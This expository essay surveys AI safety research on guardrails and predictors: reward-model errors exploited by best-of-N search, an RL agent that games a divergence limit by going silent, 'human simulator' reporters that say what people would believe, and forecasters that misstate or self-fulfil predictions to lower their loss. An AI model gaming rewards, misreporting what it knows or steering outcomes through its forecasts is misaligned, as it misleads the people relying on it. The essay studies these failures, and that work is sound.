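Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove more general results in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, and a learned scoring system called a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Huang and colleagues show that if the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the answers the language model usually writes, the loss in true quality, compared with a good way of answering, can grow in proportion to √N × ε.

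A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in N by Δ and scores the rest correctly. Its mean squared error is Δ²/N, so Δ can be as large as √N × ε while the mean squared error stays within ε². A search through N answers has about a 63% chance of finding an overrated one. With ε = 0.01, a search through 100 answers can find one overrated by 0.1, and a search through 10,000 can find one overrated by 1, which is the whole range if scores run from 0 to 1.

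No other way of selecting answers avoids the problem completely. For any method, Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss is at least ¼ × √C × ε. C measures coverage and is large when the language model rarely writes the good answers. For example, if a good system would always give one particular answer and the language model writes it once in 10,000 attempts, C is 10,000. With an average error ε of 0.01, the loss can then be at least 0.25, compared with 0.025 if C is 100. In one of their experiments, on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, even though the reward model's scores for the chosen answers remained high.

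A limit on the error for every candidate gives a much stronger guarantee than a limit on the average error. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute? (2026)* analyses a system that selects training examples by their predicted usefulness. If every prediction is within ε of the truth, the difference between two predictions is off by at most 2ε, so a search ranks two candidates correctly whenever their true values differ by more than 2ε. Realistic predictors have larger errors on a few candidates, and the paper concludes that for these predictors "blind spots, not average error, dominate". *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) likewise derives an upper limit on the loss from best-of-N sampling, and this limit grows with the reward model's largest error.

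Some errors are harmless. In the company example, the predictor could overestimate the harm of thousands of unprofitable actions without changing the final choice. Errors can even be useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies training in which a language model gradually shifts probability towards answers with higher rewards. Mediocre answers can gain so much probability that progress stalls for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly scores a mediocre answer as bad can prevent this and make training much faster.

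### Using a predictor to restrain an agent

A search can cause trouble even if the predictor is an exact Bayesian posterior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* for a common way of training language models. Developers use reinforcement learning to adjust a model's behaviour so that it earns more reward, but they penalise the model for diverging from a base model that predicts human text. The penalty is meant to stop the trained agent from doing things a person would never do.

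One difficulty is that divergence is not symmetric. Suppose a trusted person would never take a certain action, and the predictor gives it a probability of 0.01. The predictor imitates the person very well, since the person's behaviour diverges from its forecast by only 0.01 nats. An agent that takes the action every time diverges from the forecast by 4.6 nats, so a limit of 5 nats would allow it, even though its divergence from the person's behaviour is infinite.

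Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian predictor leaves this kind of gap whenever something simple happens for the first time. For every hypothesis about how the person behaves, another makes the same predictions until the new event and then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward. *Defector* at the dam has the same structure. If the exception adds 30 bits to the program, the second hypothesis has about a billionth of the first's prior weight, and the data so far can't reduce that ratio because the two have made the same predictions. An agent that starts chasing reward after the event therefore diverges from the predictor by at most 30 × ln 2, or about 21 nats, over the rest of its life. A limit on divergence looser than that does not stop the agent, even if the person would never behave that way.

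More training data barely helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred takes a longer program to describe, but Cohen and colleagues show that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is consistent with the limit on a Bayesian predictor's total error, because that limit applies to error averaged over the histories that the person's own behaviour would produce, and the agent creates a different history.

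To test the idea, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. They rewarded it for the positivity of the student's replies, as rated by another model, and limited its total divergence from the language model Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing back. Going silent used much of the permitted divergence at the start, but staying silent added little more. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the unmodified model the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

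This experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent exploited a simple behaviour that the predictor had not ruled out, but Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to reproduce exactly the failure described in the theorem.

The result also doesn't apply directly to a guardrail that estimates harm. Uncertainty about what humans would do gives more freedom to an agent that a predictor keeps close to human behaviour, but uncertainty about harm can count against an action. If hypotheses with a tenth of the posterior weight imply that an action will certainly kill someone, the estimated risk is at least 0.1, and a strict guardrail will block the action. Even with an exact posterior, a search could still find a harmful action that the guardrail allows if nearly all the weight were on hypotheses that wrongly treat the action as harmless. It could also exploit the network's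 errors in approximating the posterior.

### Abstention, safety margins and limits on search

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian average with a pessimistic predictor of the kind Michael Cohen described in 2021. This predictor gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and asks for help when those hypotheses disagree. Suppose one hypothesis gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The predictor gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.1, which leaves a 0.3 probability of asking for help.

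If the true model of the human is in the set, the pessimistic probability of an action is never higher than the human's own. An agent that stays within 5 nats of the pessimistic predictor therefore also stays within 5 nats of the human, and can never do anything the human would certainly not do. The probability of asking for help also approaches zero over time, because the sum of its cubes is finite. But nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this predictor. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant hypotheses.

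Abstention helps only if withholding an answer is safe. Bengio and colleagues assume that it is, and say that situations where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis. A flood warning is one such situation, since people may stay in the valley if they hear nothing.

An operator can also leave a margin for error. Suppose the operator wants to reject any action with a posterior risk above 1%, and the network is within 0.2 percentage points of the posterior on 99.9% of questions. Under Bengio and colleagues' rule, the operator would accept an action only if the network's estimate is below 0.8%. This works for the 99.9%. But the remaining 0.1% amounts to ten actions out of 10,000, and those may be the ones a search would find. The margin protects against large errors on these few questions only if it is wider than the network's largest underestimate.

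A more selective kind of caution is to distrust high scores for unusual answers. Huang and colleagues designed an algorithm that favours high-scoring answers but limits how far it departs from what the language model usually writes. Its loss is at most a constant times √C × ε, and no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. Examining more candidates does not weaken the guarantee. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also proves, in a simplified mathematical setting, that pessimistic selection can do better than best-of-N. However, the guarantee from Huang and colleagues is weak when C is large, and their algorithm gets its best result only if the degree of caution is set according to C and ε, which are usually unknown.

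The simplest option is to search less. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* finds that choosing at random, with a preference for higher scores, can reduce the damage from a poor reward model compared with always taking the top answer. Examining fewer candidates also helps. Huang and colleagues calculate the number that best balances finding good answers against exploiting errors, but they warn that in practice it may be impossible to know where further search starts to do harm. In the company example, cutting the search from 10,000 candidates to ten lowers the chance of a harmful choice from almost 100% to 1%, but also misses most of the best harmless actions. The risk also grows with each decision. After 100 decisions with ten new candidates each, the software has examined 1,000 candidates, and its chance of having made at least one harmful choice has risen to 63%.

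## Whether the hypotheses describe the world or what people say about it

A guardrail is only useful if it forecasts harm itself, not just records of harm. But predictors learn from text and sensor readings, and a predictor can score perfectly by modelling how those records are produced. In the dam example, *report* forecast what the engineers would log, not the state of the wall. Suppose the log is the only data, and it says "holding" on the day of the flood. The weight on *world* then falls from 0.5 to 0.1, because *world* gave that entry a probability of only 0.1. This update improves the predictor's forecasts of the log but makes its forecasts of floods worse.

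### A diamond behind a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same difficulty using the example of a building that protects a diamond. A predictor receives recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions by the building's machinery, and forecasts what the camera will show. A search then picks the actions whose forecast footage looks best to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage.

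Suppose locking the doors has a 0.95 probability of keeping the diamond safe and visible on camera. Another plan lets a thief take the diamond but puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, and the camera then shows a diamond with a probability of 0.99. A predictor that is exactly right about the footage gives these same probabilities, so a search for the plan most likely to show a diamond on camera selects the photograph. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but the search could still select a plan that fools all of them.

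The predictor must have represented the photograph somewhere in its computation to forecast the footage so well. This knowledge is called latent because the person asking cannot observe the facts it concerns. The obvious way to elicit it is to add a second output, called a reporter, that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer.

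Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's model of the situation into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person who saw the footage would believe. They give the same answers in every easy case, so they have the same training loss. When a photograph covers the lens, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

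Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would separate the two, and found a counterexample to each idea:

- Someone who planned the tampering could label the footage. This catches a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a human could devise.
- AI assistants could teach people more about the world. But training a network may discover things faster than any process people can follow, which leaves tricks that even well-informed people would miss.
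- People could adopt whichever model of the world predicts best. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and they would then be unable to use it to label anything except the footage.

*ARC's first technical report* calls this last difficulty, mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's, the core of the problem. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so their counterexamples show that human simulators are possible, but not how often training would produce one.

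Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one example, a system learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system could learn to predict either the correct answer or the engineer's answer, and these differ when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem covers training that rewards answers matching an evaluator's best guess and does not favor any one of the systems that do equally well. If the evaluator would make mistakes anywhere outside the training conditions, such training may produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest system. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and a system can learn their pattern, then every system that performs optimally is a simulator.

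With perfect labels, the theorem proves only that the bad outcome is possible. It doesn't rule out methods that favor the honest system for some other reason. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe one that trains a reporter whose internal activity doesn't help predict what people will believe. But people are usually right about things they can see, so an honest reporter's activity would also help predict their beliefs.

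### When a model of the records is enough

Philosophers of science have a related dispute. Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that science aims only at "empirical adequacy", which means that a good theory has to be right about everything observable, but scientists can accept it without believing in the electrons it mentions. Scientific realists hold that science also aims at the truth about electrons, and many add that the success of modern physics would be a miracle if its account of them were badly wrong. But even van Fraassen would not have accepted *report* as a theory of the dam, because he counted as observable whatever a person in the right place could see, and anyone on the riverbank could see the wall break. A predictor's data are much narrower, since they contain only what somebody wrote down or a sensor measured.

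A model of the records is enough for some decisions. An insurer whose policies pay out according to an official rain gauge only needs a forecast of the gauge's readings. But a farmer needs to know how much rain will fall, and could lose the crop if the gauge is blocked and the predictor has learned to forecast the readings of blocked gauges. Many questions about harm also concern the world rather than the records. One example is whether a customer who orders a pathogen intends to release it. Bengio and colleagues class intentions as unobservable, so a predictor can at best infer their probability.

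### Facts as explanations of reports

LawZero's remedy starts with the training data. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven theorems go into the dataset as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a communication act, which records who said something, where and when. For example, Bengio and colleagues would enter as a fact that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, but they would not enter the claim itself as a fact. In his 2025 talk, Bengio calls this step a "truthification pipeline", because a doubtful claim becomes a true statement about who made it.

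The different forms also let an operator ask different questions, such as how likely a person is to write that a compound is safe, or how likely the compound is to be safe. A model trained on ordinary text has learned mainly to answer the first kind of question.

However, few records qualify as facts, so the predictor would get little practice with factual questions. Requirement 4.6 of the 2026 paper is meant to solve this. During training, a second model called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. If the record is that someone claimed x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among them. It can also propose others, such as "this person had a motive to lie". The predictor gives each statement a probability, and these probabilities feed into its forecast of the record. Training then adjusts them according to how well the forecast did, so even a record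 of gossip gives the predictor practice at estimating whether the gossip is true.

Take the claim that a certain compound damages the liver, and suppose that five sources all make it. One hypothesis, *separate*, treats the reports as unrelated, with each source equally likely to assert or deny the claim. It gives five assertions a probability of 0.5⁵, or 0.031. Another hypothesis, *fact*, includes a latent variable for whether the compound really damages the liver. It starts at even odds and has each source report the truth with a probability of 0.9. The probability of five assertions is then

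0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.295.

This is 9.4 times as high. Under *fact*, the first report raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to 0.9, so the forecast probability that the second source will agree rises from 0.5 to 0.82. After five reports, the claim has a probability of 0.99998.

This advantage means that a code based on *fact* could store these five reports in 3.2 fewer bits than one based on *separate*. *Fact* needs a longer program, because it has to describe how the truth affects what sources write, but it can reuse this description for every claim. If reports do arise this way, *fact* saves an average of 1.7 bits per claim, so the savings would outweigh an extra 1,000 bits of program after about 600 claims.

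Assumption 4.10 states that, with enough data, the hypotheses with most of the posterior weight will typically use facts to explain what people say. Bengio and colleagues add that the world usually causes people's beliefs, so a model that includes those causes should predict their reports better. Facts also constrain one another in a way that reports don't, since two people can make contradictory statements.

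But the five reports are evidence for any common cause, whether or not that cause is a fact. The hypothesis *consensus* is the same as *fact*, except that its latent variable is whether toxicologists believe the compound damages the liver. Each source repeats the prevailing belief with a probability of 0.9. *Consensus* also gives the five reports a probability of 0.295, so compression provides no basis for choosing between the two hypotheses.

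Laboratory tests can help distinguish *fact* from *consensus*. A test that is right 95% of the time will agree with the five sources about 95% of the time if the latent variable is the fact, but only half the time if it is a consensus unrelated to the facts. If *fact* is correct, each tested claim favours it by 0.71 bits on average, and 100 tested claims would favour it by a factor of more than 10²¹. This would rule out a consensus unrelated to the facts. In a more realistic version of *consensus*, toxicologists read the tests and are usually right, so its predictions differ from those of *fact* only where the toxicologists are wrong.

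The best explanation of the reports probably contains both variables: the state of the liver influences what toxicologists believe, and their beliefs influence what they write. Assumption 4.10 would then be correct, and I expect it to hold for most of science. It is harder to determine which variable the predictor uses when someone asks whether it is true that the compound damages the liver.

Toxicologists' shared belief causes the reports more directly than the fact does, so it predicts them better. Suppose that the belief has a 0.9 probability of being right, and that each source has a 0.99 probability of repeating it. If "x is true" refers to the belief, the five reports have a probability of 0.475. If it refers to the fact, and the hypothesis has no separate variable for the belief, they have a probability of 0.282. Training on the reports alone would therefore shift the meaning of "x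 is true" towards "toxicologists believe x".

The Explainer can reduce this pressure by proposing "toxicologists believe x" as a separate statement, so that "x is true" can refer to the liver. Bengio and colleagues also argue that compression favors the intended meaning. The same words appear in measurements, proofs, translations and contradictions, and a predictor that gave them a different meaning in each place would compress the data less well. Assumption 4.11 states that, with enough data and computation, the predictor will not confidently rule out the intended meaning. The paper supports this with informal arguments and describes both assumptions as premises to test, not as proven results.

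### Five copies of one mistake

Suppose the claim about the liver is false, and four of the sources copied it from the first without checking. The table gives the probability that the claim is true under different assumptions about where the reports came from. The last column gives that probability after a laboratory test that is right 95% of the time has found no damage.

| Assumed origin of the five reports | After the reports | After the contrary test |
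|---|---|---|
| Each source checked for itself | 0.99998 | 0.9997 |
| Four sources copied the first | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Either of these, with equal prior weight | 0.94 | 0.44 |

A predictor that treats the five reports as independent gives the false claim a probability close to 1, and the test hardly lowers it. If the predictor recognises the copying, it counts the five reports as one, and a single test is enough to make the claim improbable. Identical wording would help it recognise the copying, as would the dates, venues and authors in the contextualised data. This is an advantage over training on unlabelled text, where a claim that appears five times just looks more common.

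Even so, until someone runs a test, the correct posterior for this false claim is 0.94 or 0.90. If the copied mistake had been that the compound is harmless, the estimated risk of liver damage would be 0.06 when the origin of the reports is unknown. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would still block the compound, but one with a limit of 10% would let it through. More computation would not help, since the predictor already gives the correct posterior.

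The damage is worse if the mistake enters the dataset as a fact. Conditioning on a statement gives it a probability of 1, so no later evidence could correct the mistake. The sorting therefore has to be very reliable, but it involves judgement. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, although it is a conclusion from many studies and not a single measurement. Bengio and colleagues expect sorting errors to be rare, and recommend data quality checks and more frequent abstention where safety is critical.

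### Topics that nobody has measured

Some topics, such as whether a head of government privately intends to keep a treaty, have thousands of reports and almost no measurements. Under Requirement 4.6, the predictor must still estimate the truth of each claim about the treaty, but those estimates can be tested only against further claims. If the hypothesis that the leader is sincere predicts the same speeches as the hypothesis that the leader is skilfully pretending, their relative weights depend on the prior.

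Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn from measured topics how the truth affects what people say, and to use language to apply this to statements of a kind it has never seen confirmed. That should work well if people are about as reliable on the new topic as on the old ones. But if claims on which all sources agree turn out to be true 95% of the time on measured topics, applying that figure to the treaty would be a mistake, because officials have more reason to mislead people about their intentions than toxicologists have to mislead them about the liver. A predictor that also models motives could correct for this if it has seen enough exposed lies by people in similar positions.

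The 2026 paper says the predictor should be uncertain or abstain when the data do not determine what a statement means. This is the right response, but it depends on whether the predictor detects the ambiguity. A human simulator would not be uncertain about the treaty if most commentators were confident.

### Whether safety needs the full solution

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design only partly solves eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The design can report beliefs that it can put into words, but a network might hold information in a form that the Explainer cannot express. They argue that safety does not require a full solution. The simplest reason, which Bengio gives in his talk, is that an operator can trust the confident answers and treat "unknown" as dangerous. In the worst case, he says, the predictor will confirm only what humans could have established themselves.

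The photograph in front of the lens is a problem for this argument. A human simulator would answer that the diamond was safe, not "unknown", because a person watching the footage would be sure of it. The engineer would likewise be sure that the code with the subtle bug was correct. Bengio's argument works if the predictor has learned what is true and answers "unknown" where it cannot tell. If it has learned what people would accept as established, it will be confidently wrong wherever they would be, and a search for attractive actions may select exactly those cases.

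Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to Scientist AI, and Ward co-wrote both papers. LawZero could answer that the theorem assumes training that doesn't favour any one of the systems that match the evaluator equally well. Training towards the posterior does, in principle, favour some over others, because the posterior gives a definite probability to "the diamond is in the room". But if the direct translator and the human simulator correspond to hypotheses that fit all the records equally well, only the prior can favour one over the other, and whether it favours the right one depends on the compression argument.

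The 2026 paper also argues that changes in meaning are dangerous only if they line up to let a particular harm through, and that this should be rare. Isolated misunderstandings probably are harmless. But a shift from "true" to "what people would say is true" is one simple change that would alter the answers to every question on which people are mistaken. It could hide a harm that nobody has recognised, even if the predictor has no goal. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic shift would be dangerous if it matched the harm in question, but they have not measured how likely training is to produce one.

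Bengio said in his talk that he could not completely rule out that the meaning of latent variables would drift. He suggested checking whether the predictor uses words as an ordinary language model does. The paper proposes more detailed tests, such as asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said, and checking that answers stay the same when questions are paraphrased or translated. These tests would catch a confused predictor, but one that simulated people well would pass most of them, because people's beliefs also stay the same under translation. To expose it, the testers need cases where they know the truth and the people who produced the records did not.

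The paper reports no experiments on contextualised training. It suggests training an existing language model further on contextualised data and comparing the results, although Scientist AI itself would not start from such a model. The nearest evidence comes from the networks trained on orbits and Othello, where researchers could check what a network had learned because they already knew the right answer.

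Other researchers are trying to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity instead of relying on its answers. Friedl and colleagues cite work on "activation oracles" (2025), which are language models trained to explain neural networks' internal activity. They also call for tests on models that researchers have given hidden knowledge, so that the results can be checked against a known answer. An activation oracle has to learn from examples what patterns of activity mean. If people can supply those examples only for facts they can check, the oracle too could learn to report what people would believe.

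## Predictions that change what they predict

Most of the forecasts so far have been about events that the forecasts didn't affect. But people read forecasts and act on them. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The newspaper would then have made its own forecast come true, like the footballer who predicts a defeat and throws the match.

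In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if releasing it changes the probability of what it predicts. For example, traffic forecasts divert drivers. A lender that expects an applicant to default will charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Publishing a forecast p for an event can change the event's probability, and f(p) is the probability after publication. A forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after it is announced. Mathematicians call such a value of p a fixed point of f.

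### A bank with two correct forecasts

Suppose depositors ignore any published failure probability below 0.5, and the bank then fails with probability 0.02. If the published probability is 0.5 or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 0.99.

| Published probability of failure | Actual probability of failure | Expected log loss | Self-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
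| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.098 | yes |
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.374 | no |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.693 | no |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | yes |

If published, a forecast of either 0.02 or 0.99 for the probability that the bank fails would be correct. A system that picks the forecast with the lowest expected log loss will publish 0.99. Compared with publishing 0.02, this lowers its expected loss by 0.042 nats and raises the chance that the bank fails from 2% to 99%.

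Minimizing log loss is enough to make the system do this. Log loss is lower when outcomes are closer to certain, and a bank in the middle of a run is slightly more predictable than a calm one. If calm banks failed with a probability of 0.005, the calm forecast would have the lower loss (0.031), and the system would publish that forecast instead.

An error bound doesn't distinguish between the two forecasts, because it limits only the excess loss over a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Each forecast equals the true probability once the newspaper publishes it, so its excess loss is zero.

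Some situations have no self-consistent forecast. For example, if a road is certain to jam when the published probability of a jam is below 0.5, and never jams when it is 0.5 or above because drivers stay away, then every forecast is wrong. Perdomo and colleagues use a case with this structure to show that a predictor retrained on each new outcome can alternate between 1 and 0 forever. If people's reactions vary smoothly with the forecast, at least one self-consistent forecast always exists. If a change in the forecast always moves the true probability by a smaller amount, there is exactly one.

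### What scoring rules reward

A proper scoring rule gives an honest forecast the best expected score, provided that the forecast can't affect the outcome. Log loss and squared error are both proper. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) investigates whether any such rule still rewards honesty when forecasts do affect outcomes. The paper defines an honest forecast as a self-consistent one.

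In general, no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that a self-consistent forecast scores best. For any such rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a situation in which that forecast is the only self-consistent one, yet another report has a better expected score. They also prove that if the response to forecasts varies smoothly and comes from a sufficiently spread-out range of possibilities, the best-scoring report is almost never a self-consistent one between 0 and 1.

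Suppose the probability that a borrower defaults on a loan is 0.16 plus a fifth of the published forecast. The only forecast that equals the default probability it produces is 0.20, with an expected squared error of 0.160. If the lender's model reports 0.10 instead, the borrower gets a better interest rate and defaults with probability 0.18. The report is wrong by 0.08, but the expected squared error falls to 0.154. Near an honest forecast, a small misstatement adds almost nothing to the expected error, while the resulting change in the borrower's behaviour makes the outcome noticeably more predictable.

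Oesterheld and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the misstatement. For squared error and two outcomes, the limit is the strength of the forecast's influence times the distance between the report and 0.5. For the loan, the limit is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which is exactly the error in the example. In their simulations with this scoring rule, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

In the paper's own version of the bank run, depositors react gradually and the self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. With the paper's formula, reporting a probability of about 0.97 gives the lowest expected log loss, and the probability of a run is then about 0.94. A system that minimised its expected loss would therefore make a run more likely and overstate the probability of one.

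When a question has two possible outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a scoring rule that brings the best report as close to self-consistent as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. Even with two, the scoring rule doesn't determine which self-consistent forecast the system will give. At the first bank, both 0.02 and 0.99 would be self-consistent.

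### Where retraining ends up

Most developers release a model, collect new data and train again, without calculating the effects of their forecasts. In the loan example, repeated retraining from a forecast of zero gives 0.16, 0.192, 0.198 and 0.1997. Each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance to the honest forecast of 0.20, and the procedure never produces the misleading forecast of 0.10.

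Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem uses three quantities:

- ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which has to be positive.

Each retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than 1, and retraining converges to a single stable model, which is the best model for the data it produces. In the loan example, squared error has β = γ and ε is 0.2, which is below the threshold of 1, so retraining converges.

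Retraining can fail to converge if any of the assumptions fails. Suppose the default probability is 0.10 plus 1.5 times the forecast, up to a maximum of 1. Successive forecasts are then 0.10, 0.25, 0.475, 0.81 and 1. The fifth forecast is accurate because it makes default certain, but the borrower would have repaid with probability 0.9 if the forecast had been zero.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that strong influence need not be this destructive. Suppose part of what the model predicts does not depend on the model, such as a product's intrinsic quality. Retraining with suitable regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model from becoming too extreme, then converges to the direction of that part, however strong the model's influence is. A direction gives the relative sizes of a set of predictions but not their absolute level, so the result is better suited to ranking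 products than to estimating the probability of a disaster.

The Perdomo theorem does not cover the threshold at the first bank, because a tiny increase in a forecast just under 0.5 can raise the chance of a run from 0.02 to 0.99. Retraining still settles quickly, at 0.02 from any starting forecast below 0.5 and at 0.99 from any other. The starting forecast alone determines whether depositors run, and the lower loss at 0.99 has no effect. Convergence therefore removes the incentive to make outcomes predictable, but it is not evidence that the forecast is harmless.

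### Searching for a prophecy and drifting into one

Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is about a machine that learns to predict anything. Its makers argue over whether it will manipulate the world with self-fulfilling prophecies. One engineer thinks it can't, because the machine does not distinguish its answer from the event it expects. Asking how likely the event is, given the answer, would then be like asking how likely it is given that it happens.

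The discussion that followed distinguished two ways a predictor could arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast. It could search, by working out what would happen after each possible report and releasing the one with the smallest expected error. In the bank example, this leads to a report of 0.99. It could also drift, as in retraining, where each update moves the forecast towards the most recent outcome.

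Ordinary training makes small local corrections, so it tends to let predictions drift rather than search for ones that would make outcomes easier to predict. If a language model predicts that the European Union will pass potato laws and it passes corn laws instead, training raises the probability of "corn". This update doesn't reward the model for making legislation easier to predict. In the loan example, the correction at the honest forecast of 0.20 is zero, because 20% of borrowers default when that is the forecast. A procedure that used the same squared error but also counted the forecast's effect on borrowers would keep adjusting the forecast until it reached 0.10.

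Drift can still produce results that look planned. In one example from the discussion, a person often does what the machine predicts. This makes their behaviour a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and the predictions that work best as suggestions become habits. The result is a self-fulfilling prophecy that neither was looking for. If the machine learns to anticipate this process, it may predict the eventual habits straight away, in which case part of the search for self-fulfilling predictions happens inside the predictor.

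A further argument is that training selects models that make few errors. If the predictions affect the data used to score them, a model that happens to make self-fulfilling forecasts will score well, and enough training should favour it. This argument no longer holds if developers train the model on data it cannot affect and then freeze its weights.

A predictor might also fulfil a belief about itself. Suppose it has learned that the box on the desk, which is in fact the predictor, always gives the self-fulfilling answer that sells the most paper. Someone asks how likely their digital files are to survive. A low probability would lead them to print everything out and neglect their backups, so it would be correct. A predictor that expects the box to give that answer will give it, making its belief true. This could happen even if training never rewarded paper sales, although it is unclear how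 a predictor would acquire such a belief.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a pure predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as good as it can and never uses one to make later ones easier. Such a system would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts. But in the bank example, a single forecast affects its own outcome, so a myopic system that searched for the report with the lowest expected loss would still publish 0.99.

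### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, which he and Xavier O'Rorke describe in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), prevents a forecast's effects from changing its score. An oracle in this literature is an AI system that only answers questions. With a small probability, a random device hides the oracle's answer from everyone until the outcome is known, and an automatic process then scores it. If people read the answer instead, the oracle gets a fixed score whatever happens.

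The oracle has no advance information about whether people will read its answer, and the answer is scored only if they don't. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what will happen if nobody reads it. At the bank, the chance of failure without a published forecast is 0.02. Reporting 0.99 can't improve the oracle's score, because that report could cause a run only if people read it, and then it wouldn't be scored.

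This removes the incentive to steer, but publishing the forecast can still change the outcome. If a weaker bank would fail with probability 0.6 when nobody publishes a forecast, the oracle reports 0.6. The newspaper prints it, depositors run, and the probability of failure rises to 0.99. The forecast is now too low, and publishing it has caused harm. For other questions, readers want the forecast to turn out wrong. If the oracle predicts that a dam will fail unless someone reads the warning, engineers can read it and reinforce the dam.

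The method also needs a lot of questions. If the device hides one answer in 100, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes 100,000 questions. The hidden answers must also have no effect on what people do. If a second oracle answers the same question and people read its forecast, the outcome depends on that forecast, and two similar systems might each give an answer that comes true because people read it from the other.

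An easier variation is to ask how people without access to any AI would probably find a cure for Alzheimer's disease, instead of asking for the cure itself. The answer then describes a world that it can't affect. This relies on the predictor interpreting the question as intended. Nobody can score the answer directly, either.

### Making forecasters compete

People often use forecasts to choose between actions, which gives the forecaster another opportunity to steer. Suppose a company can launch a product now, with a 0.6 probability of success, or wait a year, with a 0.05 probability of success. The company asks a forecaster for both probabilities and takes the action with the higher forecast.

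An honest forecaster has an expected log loss of 0.67, because the launch is hard to predict. If the forecaster instead gives the immediate launch a probability of 0.01, the company waits, and an accurate forecast for waiting has an expected loss of only 0.20. Because the company waits, nobody tests the false forecast about launching now. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that a decision-maker who relies on one forecaster in this way cannot in general ensure the best choice.

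Rubi Hudson argues in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) that several forecasters can overcome this result if their scores are zero-sum. Suppose the company asks two equally well-informed forecasters, acts on the most favourable forecast, and scores each forecaster by how much better it did than its rival. If both give the launch 0.01, either can gain by switching to the honest 0.6. The company will then launch, and the honest forecaster will have an expected lead of 2.1 nats. Exaggerating the chance of success doesn't help either, because the company would take that action and the exaggerating forecaster would have a lower expected score than an honest rival. Neither forecaster gains by making the outcome more predictable, since that helps both equally.

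Alternatives exist, but they have greater drawbacks. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a single forecaster will be honest if the decision-maker chooses at random and gives every action some chance of being picked, but this means occasionally taking actions that look terrible. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's (2020) scheme, the expert chooses the action and is rewarded in proportion to the benefit. This gives the expert a stake in the outcome, which the designers of a pure predictor want to avoid.

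Competition works less well when people react directly to the published number. Suppose the newspaper prints the average of two forecasts about the bank, and both forecasters have been reporting 0.02. If one switches to 0.99, the average rises to 0.505, depositors run, and the forecaster who caused the run beats its rival by 3.8 nats. A forecaster can also gain by steering the company towards an action it knows much more about than its rival does, because its lead will be largest there.

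### Removing consequences from training

Bengio and colleagues try to keep the consequences of releasing a prediction out of Scientist AI's training altogether, rather than look for a score that rewards honesty.

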